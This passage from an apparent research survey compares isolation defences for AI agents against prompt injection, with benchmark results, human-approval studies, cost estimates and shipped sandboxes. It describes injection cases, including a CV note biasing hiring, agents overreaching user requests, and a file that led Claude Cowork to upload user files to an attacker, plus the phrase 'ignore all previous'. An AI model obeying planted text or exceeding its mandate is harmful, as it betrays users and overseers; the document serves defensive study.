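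| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| | FIDES | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

In the paper's headline results, PRUDENTIA completes up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without approvals and reduces the approval load by up to 1.9 times. The 9% is a gain of nine percentage points with o3-mini, while the 1.9 comes from o4-mini. With o3-mini, the load barely fell. The improvements were much larger with GPT-5, though those results appear only in an appendix. PRUDENTIA's completion rate without approvals was almost 16 points higher than FIDES's, and its approval load was less than a fifth of FIDES's. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures, although it completed more tasks when approvals were unlimited.

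The evidence supports the objection about baselines for GPT-5. The usual comparison would show a loss of 15 points, from the ordinary agent's 72.3% to FIDES's 57.1%. On equal terms, FIDES leads by 22 points with no approvals and by about 7 with unlimited approvals. For GPT-4o, the objection explains much less of the loss. The usual comparison gives a loss of 22 points, and 16 of them remain even when FIDES has unlimited approvals, so missing approvals can't account for those 16. GPT-4o evidently had trouble working with hidden data, as it did in Costa and colleagues' own tests.

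The researchers also tested the ordinary agent with labels and policies but no hidden variables. With o3-mini, its approval load fell from 48.2 to 32.4 and its completion rate stayed at 62.5%. They base their claim that even basic controls do not reduce utility on this comparison. The unchanged completion rate is unsurprising, because in this setup the labels affect only which calls need approval, and the test grants every approval.

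PRUDENTIA outperforms FIDES for two reasons. On data-independent tasks, it avoids opening variables unnecessarily, which raised task completion without human approvals by up to 25%. On data-dependent tasks, it chooses between endorsement and approval, which reduced the human approval load by a factor of up to 2.5.

These reductions in approvals are small in absolute terms because AgentDojo's tasks are short. With GPT-5, the ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, FIDES about one for every two, and PRUDENTIA about one for every eleven. A person who answers hundreds of requests in a long coding session might avoid far more, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

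A run with no approvals can still leave the user with a security decision. In the run where the user wanted a password-reset link, the agent finds two emails, one from the service's own domain and one from an aol.com address. It gives the user a link from the first without needing any approval, but the user still has to judge whether the link is safe.

### Results on WASP

WASP is a benchmark for agents that use websites. Each of its 84 test cases has an attack planted in a post or issue on a simulated copy of GitLab or Reddit. PRUDENTIA labelled all content written by site users as untrusted and hid it from the planner, but left the site's own buttons and menus visible.

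PRUDENTIA needed no approvals with any of the four models tested (GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini), and no attack on it succeeded. The ordinary agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task on average. Attacks diverted it in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases. PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. With o4-mini on Reddit, PRUDENTIA completed 63.9% of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 36.1% because the planted text often confused it.

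However, the 84 cases contain only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Both are data-independent, so the agent never has to read what anyone wrote. The researchers note that FIDES performs similarly on WASP and leave out its results, so the zero comes from hiding the text rather than from PRUDENTIA's planning. WASP shows that isolation can make an agent more useful under attack, but it provides no evidence about tasks like the to-do list.

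### How well people judge an agent's requests

The researchers assume that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. Studies of users suggest that people are far less reliable than this. The researchers acknowledge that people tire of approval prompts, and leave the design of better ones to future work.

The most direct test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own projects were not at risk, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing most prompts with an automatic check. People may well be more careful with their own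 files, but they would have to be several times more careful for human approval to be a dependable defence.

The decline over a session is a reason to ask for approval less often, as PRUDENTIA does. But even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone won't make people good at spotting attacks.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found no benefit from fewer prompts. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 for participants to decide. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

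| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model handles some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The second group's setup is the closest to an agent with labels, because software decided the clear cases and people saw only the doubtful ones. Its members were no stricter than those who judged everything. People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about, including requests to read private messages. The study tested overreach, not attacks, and some of the extra actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, might have been welcome. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, and the study can't show why that group approved more.

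A request for endorsement differs from a permission prompt because the user judges a document instead of an action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A ten-item list resembles a plan, so people might read it more carefully than a single command. But users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a planted item.

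There is some evidence that people often fail to notice when an agent has been compromised. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people on ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour a particular candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd when the only warning came at the start. This rose to 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others. An endorsement request would at least direct attention to the right document, which the experiment didn't do, but it would need to show exactly what the agent will read, or even a careful user could miss a hidden note.

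The wording of an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for users to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on one line. The PRUDENTIA researchers suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter. This would help a user see that an instruction came from a stranger, but not whether a colleague's genuine email contains a forged request.

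Endorsement is less secure when users judge poorly, but the ordinary agent's security suffers more. With GPT-5, the ordinary agent relied on about 52 approvals, compared with about 7 for PRUDENTIA. An inattentive user can't let an attack through when PRUDENTIA completes a data-independent task without asking. But if the user endorses a to-do list, protection against a planted item depends almost entirely on how carefully they read it.

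Approvals can also come from software. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If a model can screen actions this well without interrupting anyone, the ordinary agent's unlimited approvals require almost no human effort, and the usual comparison is fairer than the PRUDENTIA researchers allow. The ordinary agent would still be less secure, since the check missed 11%. The researchers didn't test PRUDENTIA against an agent screened this way because they limited their comparison to defences that offer guarantees.

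## Comparisons of weaker and stronger models

Better models should help a secured agent with the tasks its design allows, but not with those it rules out. They also make undefended agents more capable, so the gap in usefulness between them narrows only if the secured agent improves more. Developers now also train models to resist prompt injection, which might make isolation unnecessary.

### Evidence that the loss shrinks

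Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o and with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with no attacker and with FIDES's policies on. The last column is for a perfect model that completes every data-independent task and no others.

| Setting | GPT-4o, undefended | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, undefended | o1, FIDES | Perfect model, FIDES |
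|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 95 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 90 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 56.2 | 56 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 54.3 | 57 |
| Unweighted mean | 84.3 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 75 |

The undefended agent did about equally well with both models, but FIDES did better with o1, so the gap between FIDES and the undefended agent fell from 34 points to 23. FIDES improved most on travel tasks, from 41% to 68%, which Costa and colleagues attribute to o1's better use of variables and the quarantined model.

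In banking and Slack, o1 completed almost as many tasks as FIDES allows, so any further gains have to come from workspace and travel. A somewhat better model could still narrow the gap between results with and without FIDES. But a perfect model would complete every task without a defense and about 75% with FIDES, a gap of about 25 points, which is slightly larger than o1's.

A stronger model doesn't help every design. With policies on, the planner that sees only variable names and has no quarantined model averaged 46% with GPT-4o and 20% with o1. Its score on travel tasks fell from 44% to 4%. GPT-4o had earned some of its points by guessing. The planner was instructed to stop if it needed hidden data, and o1 may have followed that instruction more often.

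PRUDENTIA improved more with the stronger model. With GPT-4o and no human approvals, it trailed the ordinary agent with unlimited approvals by 30 points, but with GPT-5 it matched that agent. On AgentDojo, a strong model and a planner that knows the policies can apparently close the gap.

Foerster and colleagues varied the planner and the screen-reading model separately in computer-use agents. They compared nine planners on 17 tasks. GPT-5 solved the most, with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. Weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens or lacked a good strategy for complicated applications. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote very similar plans each time, so retrying a failed task rarely helped.

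Changing the model that reads the screen made little difference. Within five attempts, secured agents using UI-TARS, OpenCUA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39, 40 and 41 of the same 60 tasks. However, UI-TARS, a small model, had already solved all 60 without defenses, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal any advantage of a better model.

Foerster and colleagues expect better reasoning models to make the design more useful without major changes. That is plausible, but the difference between 12 and 10 on 17 tasks could easily be chance. The planner comparison also includes no undefended agents built on the same nine models, so it shows that secured agents improve with better planners but can't show whether the gap between secured and undefended agents narrows.

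Most published results on isolation come from models released in 2024 and 2025, but a few groups have tested 2026 models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 alongside three older models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without CaMeL and with their multi-agent version of it.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo, without → with | Retention | AssetOpsBench, without → with | Retention |
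|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 → 7.2 | 26% | 64.3 → 26.8 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 → 26.8 | 35% | 75.9 → 50.9 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 → 24.7 | 32% | 81.2 → 48.2 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 → 66.0 | 76% | 87.5 → 79.5 | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 → 84.4 (45 tasks without refusals) | 93% | 88.4 → 67.9 | 77% |

The 2026 models retained much more of their usefulness than the older ones, especially on MultiAgentDojo, but the trend was not consistent. On AssetOpsBench's industrial tasks, Fable 5 lost 20 points with CaMeL and GPT-5.5 lost 8, although their scores without it were almost equal. When each agent was protected individually, Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than GPT-4.1's 17. Most of these scores have margins of error between 6 and 10 points.

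These tests had no data policies, which still made agents much less useful in Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests, even with recent models. Better planning can't unblock a call that a policy is meant to forbid. None of these experiments used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September 2026.

### Evidence that the loss grows

On a fixed set of tasks, the loss in usefulness tends to look smaller as models improve. Once an undefended agent completes nearly every task, it has little room to improve, while the secured agent can still catch up. In practice, people will probably give better agents longer and less predictable work. On such work, plans written in advance miss more steps and, in Gregory and colleagues' simulation, restrictive labels spread further.

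AgentDyn is a better test of this argument because all its tasks require replanning. Li and colleagues ran it with older and newer models from the same developers. The table shows how many of the 60 tasks each agent completed with no attacker.

| Older → newer model | Undefended | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5-mini | 28 → 39 | 4 → 14 | 11 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.1 | 32 → 37 | 4 → 9 | 18 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
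| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 36 → 43 | 8 → 10 | 20 → 17 | 0 → 0 |

CaMeL scored zero with every model, so its loss equals the number of tasks the undefended agent completed, which was 6 with Llama 3.3 70B and 43 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whatever caused the zeros, there is no sign that better models helped CaMeL.

DRIFT completed fewer tasks with each newer model, but its scores are too erratic to show a trend. Progent did better with each newer model, but its gap never narrowed. The gap grew from 24 to 25 tasks in the first pair, stayed at 28 in the second and grew from 28 to 33 in the third.

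Newer designs such as ROPE and ATrust lose much less usefulness on AgentDyn, but their published results on it use older models, so it is unclear how much they would lose with a stronger model.

The computer-use results also show a larger loss for the stronger agent, Claude. With one attempt at each task, Claude retained 28% of its performance and UI-TARS retained 85%. The choice of tasks exaggerates Claude's loss, but part of the difference is probably real. The design replaces UI-TARS's planner with a far better one, and Claude gains much less from the replacement.

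### Retention and the absolute gap

As models improve, retention and the gap in completed tasks can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Undefended | Secured | Retention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Newer model | 90 | 60 | 67% | 30 |

Securing the older agent cut the number of tasks it could complete from 40 to 20, and securing the newer one cut it from 90 to 60. The share lost fell from a half to a third, but the gap grew from 20 tasks to 30 because the undefended agent could do more than twice as much. To keep the gap at 20, the newer secured agent would have to complete 70 tasks, or 78% of what it could complete undefended.

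The same thing happens in the real results. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 retained 32% of its usefulness and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retained 26%, but GPT-4.1 lost 52 tasks and Flash-Lite lost 20. GPT-5.5 also lost 20 tasks but retained 76% of its usefulness. On AgentDyn, Progent retained 14% with GPT-4o mini and 36% with GPT-5-mini, but it lost one more task with GPT-5-mini.

Retention and the gap matter for different decisions. In the invented example, a company that always secures its agents gets three times as much done with the newer model, and more than the older model could do without security. A company deciding whether to keep the controls on compares 60 with them on to 90 with them off, and keeping them on gives up more work than it did with the older model. Better models can therefore make secured agents much more useful while increasing the temptation to turn the security off.

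### Resistance trained into models

If a model reliably ignored planted instructions, an agent could read everything and still act safely. Meta SecAlign 70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist such instructions. On AgentDyn, SecAlign completed 55% of tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%, while the original Llama completed 10% with an attack success rate of 11.9%. SecAlign was therefore far more useful but only slightly more secure. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo was 1.9%, which suggests that its resistance carries over only partly to unfamiliar tasks.

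Some general-purpose models did better without any added defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72% of AgentDyn's tasks with an attack success rate of 0.9%, and GPT-5-mini completed 65% with a rate of 0.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on the standard attack wording. The attack success rates rose to 3.0% and 2.1% when Li and colleagues wrote attacks for AgentDyn's own scenarios. They consider existing attacks weak against frontier models.

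A low attack success rate can also mean that a model isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. On MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which could also do few of the user's tasks, and 36% of the time against GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 is capable and resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented no successful attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by 20.

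Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading this result as general resistance to attacks. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. The result would be a good reason to drop CaMeL if real attackers used only the benchmark's attacks.

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In one, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to a summary of the same card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts in each scenario.

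These rates depend on the attack's route and the agent's working environment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how planted text reaches an agent. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

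Repeated attempts are one reason why a low rate isn't a guarantee. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.41% and *n* is 200, the formula gives 56%. The true figure for Fable 5 is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent. For Opus 4.6's graphical interface, the formula gives almost 100%, but the actual figure was 78.6%, so evidently every attempt failed in some scenarios while early attempts succeeded in others. But an attacker can also send the same text to many agents. If a million agents read text that works 0.41% of the time, about 4,100 of them will follow it.

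Isolation's guarantee holds however many times an attacker tries and however the attack is worded. Planted text can't add a line to a CaMeL program, although it can change the values the program uses if no policy prevents it. Training against planted instructions also does little against false claims that would justify an action if they were true, like those that misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests.

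How much a residual rate matters depends on what the agent can do. A rate of 0.41% may be acceptable for an agent that edits code in a sandbox with no secrets and no network access, where a failure does little damage. It is much less acceptable for an agent that pays invoices all day based on emails that anyone can send. Such an agent could keep strict controls on payments and rely on the model's resistance for everything else, to avoid much of the loss of usefulness.

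Resistant models can also make isolation designs safer. A quarantined model that is harder to fool will return fewer false addresses and amounts, including in cases that the policies don't cover.

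## Running costs and the work of writing policies

Better models can narrow the gap in completed tasks, but an isolated agent usually still costs more to run. Companies generally pay for a model by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and pay more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. They also need people to label data and write policies. Measured token use ranges from under twice to about 30 times that of an undefended agent, partly because researchers use different baselines.

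### Where the extra tokens come from

For the March invoice request, an ordinary agent would call its model four times, once for each of three tool calls and once for the final reply. CaMeL could finish with two model calls, one to write the program and one to extract the address. Tallam and Miller (2025) write in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a paper from the security company SentinelAI, that using two models effectively doubles the number of calls, but the effect clearly depends on the task.

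CaMeL's calls are longer than an ordinary agent's, though, because the planner's prompt has to include instructions on writing programs for the interpreter, and the planner writes a whole program instead of one short tool call. Interpreting ten emails separately adds ten calls to the quarantined model. If the program fails or a policy blocks it, the planner may have to write another program.

Planning is expensive because the tokens a model writes cost more than those it reads. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on 17 computer-use tasks, the planner used about a quarter of the CaMeL version's tokens but accounted for $3.90 of its $5.40 cost. The researchers ran the small model that read the screen on their own machines and counted it as free.

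The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. The CaMeL version calls its planner once per attempt, while the FIDES version calls it again at every step and sends the full history each time. If the planner starts with *s* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then over *n* calls it reads a total of

*n*·*s* + *a*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

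If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds 500 (both values are invented), the model reads 5,000 tokens over one call, 72,500 over 10 calls and 590,000 over 40.

An undefended agent also rereads its history, but the FIDES version takes more steps because its planner must make separate calls to describe the screen, check the description and find a button. The planner could make up to 70 calls per attempt, while the undefended agent stopped after 15 steps. FIDES should add much less overhead with text tools such as email, where both agents call the planner about once per tool call.

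The totals for the secured agents cover up to five attempts at each task, while the undefended agent apparently had one, so both multiples overstate how many more tokens a secured agent uses per attempt. They also count tokens read and tokens written equally. The CaMeL version read only 1.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent but wrote 35 times as many.

### Tokens and time on AgentDojo

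*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. These figures don't match the paper's own table, where the medians are 1.8 and 2.2 times and the averages are 3.6 and 6.1 times. The averages are more useful for a budget because a few very expensive tasks can make up much of the bill. Those are probably the tasks on which the planner rewrote its program several times.

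*AttriGuard* (2026) measured tokens and time while agents were under attack. The table shows CaMeL's use as a multiple of the undefended agent's. It includes a result from Wen and colleagues, who counted input and output tokens together.

| Source and model | Undefended agent | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injections*, GPT-4o | Average task | 3.6× input, 6.1× output | – |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Total for the benchmark | 7.4× | – |
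| *AttriGuard*, Llama 3.3 70B | Under the same attack | 3.9× input, 6.9× output | 7.4× |
| *AttriGuard*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Under the same attack | 10.6× input, 28× output | 14.4× |

With Gemini, the average task took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. A user might accept that delay for a job that runs overnight, but not while waiting for a reply.

Attacks can raise the running costs of both defended and undefended agents. The undefended Gemini agent spent extra tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions, and planted text may cause CaMeL to fail and retry. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that, on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks without an attack, CaMeL took 20% longer than a filter that cleans tool results. Under attack, it took 2.5 times as long as the filter. These figures compare CaMeL with another defence, so they don't show how much slower it is than an undefended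 agent.

In Wen and colleagues' tests, CaMeL used 7.4 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and completed fewer than half as many tasks. Including the tokens used on failed tasks, it used roughly 16 times as many tokens per completed task.

The paper's own design, AgentSys, used 4.0 times as many tokens in total as the undefended agent and completed about the same share of tasks. Its worker agents, approval checks and retries used the extra tokens. Because the workers don't receive the main agent's whole history, token use depends mainly on how many calls need approval. A cap on retries limits how high it can go.

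Defences without isolation can add nearly as much overhead. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that checks for the influence of planted text and cleans the agent's context. With no attacker, an agent with this defence used 2.5 times as many tokens and took 2.2 times as long as an undefended one.

Token counts are a poor guide to waiting time. Wen and colleagues found that Progent used 3.2 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and DRIFT used 2.9 times as many. But in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), Progent took only 1.2 times as long as an undefended agent, while DRIFT took 7.3 times as long.

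### The cost of one task

Foerster and colleagues' planning costs correspond to a GPT-5 price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, the average token counts from *Indirect Prompt Injections* give:

- **Undefended:** 3,764 input and 303 output tokens cost $0.0047 + $0.0030 = $0.0077.
- **CaMeL:** 13,463 input and 1,843 output tokens cost $0.0168 + $0.0184 = $0.0353.

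CaMeL costs 4.6 times as much, but the difference is less than three cents. Someone who earns $60 an hour makes that much in under two seconds, so avoiding a single approval request could easily cover it. At the same prices, the token counts that *AttriGuard* reports for Gemini would cost 2.3 cents without a defense and 39 cents with CaMeL. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a newer model may have different prices and produce more or fewer tokens.

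Tallam and Miller suggest three ways to cut running costs. A company could store the plans for common requests, such as "summarize my inbox", and reuse them. It could use ordinary code instead of a model to read data in a fixed format. It could also give the quarantined model many small jobs in one call, such as finding the amounts on 100 receipts. They report that storing plans and using ordinary code cut tokens and delay by up to 50% in their company's internal tests, but they don't publish the tests.

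Reusing a plan should be safe as long as the tools haven't changed, because a CaMeL plan depends only on the request and the tools. Combining receipts in one call is riskier, because text planted in one receipt could change the amounts the model returns for the other 99. Software would also have to give every amount the strictest label of any receipt. Running separate calls in parallel would reduce the wait without mixing the receipts, but it wouldn't save tokens.

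### Labelling data and writing policies

Even AgentDojo's four small settings need many labels and policies. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 tools with side effects, each with its own CaMeL policy, and 46 without, whose results need labels. For 22 of those 46, a fixed label only partly captures CaMeL's rule, because trust depends on facts such as who wrote a calendar entry. Someone has to write code that works out the label each time.

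The work of writing policies starts again with each new set of tools. To test CaMeL on the tasks in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the researchers wrote new policies and labelled the individual fields of every tool result.

A policy may also need updating when an existing tool changes. Suppose an email tool gains an option to send blind copies. A policy that checks only the "recipient" field would let an attacker's address through in the blind-copy field. If the developers block every field they haven't reviewed, the agent can't use the new feature until someone updates the policy.

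Tallam and Miller warn of "policy sprawl" in companies with hundreds of tools, where different teams write duplicate or inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. They recommend writing rules in a dedicated policy language such as Rego, so that many tools can share a rule like "share only within the company". A shared rule is easier to test and correct, but a mistake in it affects every tool that uses it.

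They also propose sorting actions into three tiers by risk. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any value was untrusted. Full checks and stronger approval would apply only to actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as payments and emails. This would leave fewer detailed policies to write, but someone would still have to choose the right tier for each action. Even fetching a web page requires that choice, because the address can leak a secret.

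Tallam and Miller don't estimate how many hours any of this takes. If writing policies took half an hour for each of AgentDojo's 74 tools, the total would be 37 hours, or $2,220 at $60 an hour. In the GPT-5 example, that would pay for CaMeL's extra tokens on about 80,000 tasks. The half hour is an assumption, but the estimate suggests that a small company could easily spend more on writing policies than on running the models.

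### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, turns a CaMeL program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between those points. The map records which tool the program calls at each point and which values come from untrusted sources. A standard verification program called nuXmv then checks every path for rule violations.

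The rules use temporal logic, which describes what must hold over the course of a run. One rule for payments is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

"AG" means "at every point on every path", so the program must never send money if the recipient or the amount is untrusted. If nuXmv finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path in its explanation to the planner.

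CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about what must happen later. In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, an agent that investigates security alerts must eventually resolve or escalate every incident it opens. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for such an agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because they had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL couldn't enforce.

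The check assumes that either branch of a condition may run and that a loop may run any number of times. It also treats a value as untrusted if it can't determine the value's source in advance. Because of these cautious assumptions, it can block safe programs.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, with no attacker and with almost all plan repair switched off. Both systems blocked 17 plans, and CaMeLoT did so before the agent spent anything on running them. Seven tasks succeeded only with CaMeL and nine only with CaMeLoT. CaMeLoT runs before CaMeL's checks and doesn't replace them, so the combined system would still block most of those nine tasks.

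The early check therefore avoids some wasted runs but adds false alarms. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that it saves tokens overall, because a false alarm often requires only one more round of planning. That is plausible for long tasks, but they counted blocked plans, not tokens.

### Policies written by models

A model can write a policy in seconds and tailor it to one request. *Sapien* (2026) argues that fixed policies suit an agent with a single purpose but not a general assistant, which should take different actions for every request. In its design, a model writes a policy from the user's request, and software enforces that policy on every tool call. The paper concludes that today's models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies".

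*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that when a model wrote each policy in one go, 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid an action were wrong. The model often made refusal the default but left out the rule forbidding the action. Among policies that should have depended on ownership, 60% lacked that condition. Other errors widened access, such as letting every nurse see a record meant only for the assigned nurse. These policies can be valid code, so a syntax check doesn't catch the mistakes.

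CaMeLoT removes some errors by limiting what the model writes. When Nikolaou and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano to write temporal logic directly, 419 of its 655 formulas used names that didn't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 made only one such error in 494 formulas. In CaMeLoT, the model instead fills in a fixed form, such as "this tool only after that one", and ordinary code writes the formula. Every formula was then valid, but the model identified exactly the right set of required actions for only 85 of the 97 tasks.

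Models write better policies when they have examples of past decisions. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a model proposed access rules from logs of who had been allowed to do what. Over five runs on general IT data, it recovered an average of 91% of the true rules, and its rules wrongly granted at most 0.8% of the requests held back for testing. But a company introducing a new agent may have no such logs, and what employees have accessed in the past doesn't show what an agent should do with a stranger's email.

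People often still do part of the work of writing policies. For *Environment Steering* (2026), a model wrote policies for ten tasks, the researchers corrected them by hand, and the model used a sample of the corrected policies as examples when writing the rest. The paper acknowledges that some policies may be too strict or too loose. In *ActGov* (2026), the researchers adjusted a model's instructions after seeing how the policies it wrote performed on development tasks. *AIR* (2026) used uncorrected rules written by GPT-5 to detect and contain agents' mistakes. The rules detected 85% to 96% of incidents, depending on the type of agent, but the paper recommends human review because some rules were too narrow and others too vague.

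An attacker may also try to influence the model that writes the policy, for example in Progent, which can update its rules after reading tool results. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns its policies from records of an agent's earlier runs. With smaller models, the records included planning mistakes that made the policies worse. An attack during those runs could presumably be recorded too, and the policy would then permit it.

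Fixed rules avoid this problem while the agent runs, and checking them needs no extra model calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that the rules can still be wrong, since a rule that lacks an exception gives the same bad answer every time. But a developer can find and correct such a mistake once. When a model writes a new policy for each request, the company pays for the extra tokens every time, and probably nobody reads the policy before the agent acts.

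Sapien's policy writer works only from the user's request, which keeps out text that the agent finds later. But users sometimes paste other people's text into their requests, so an attacker's words could reach the policy writer as though the user had written them. CaMeL's planner has the same weakness. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious links and phrases such as "ignore all previous", which would catch crude attacks but not a believable invoice with the wrong account number.

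## What companies shipped, 2024 to 2026

Most isolation in products shipped by 2026 limits which files an agent can touch and which computers it can contact. Companies also rely on approval prompts, and some separate reading from acting. Label tracking has reached developers mainly as an experimental option. The product documents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub don't describe any agent that writes its whole program before reading untrusted data, as CaMeL does.

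### Sandboxes and network limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes three products that the company shipped over the previous two years. Each has a different sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running software.

The chat service claude.ai uses a temporary container on Anthropic's servers to run the code that Claude writes. A hijacked agent can do little damage there, but the agent also has no lasting workspace and can't open files on the user's computer.

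Claude Code runs on the programmer's own machine because it needs files stored there. Its sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project's workspace, and it blocks network access by default. The agent may still read secret keys elsewhere on the machine, so the network block is the main protection against theft.

Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may not understand the commands an agent tries to run. Anthropic therefore put it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares, and the user's passwords are kept outside it.

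Anthropic later loosened this design twice. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside, which it considers a minimal loss of security. It also moved out the local tool servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other software. They broke when the virtual machine updated, and some needed to reach databases on the user's computer. Anthropic now trusts these servers as much as any other program the user installs. Only the database problem involved work that the isolation had prevented, while the others concerned reliability and maintenance.

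The network filter also had a flaw: it allowed all traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork has to contact. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, which blocked the attack without removing a feature.

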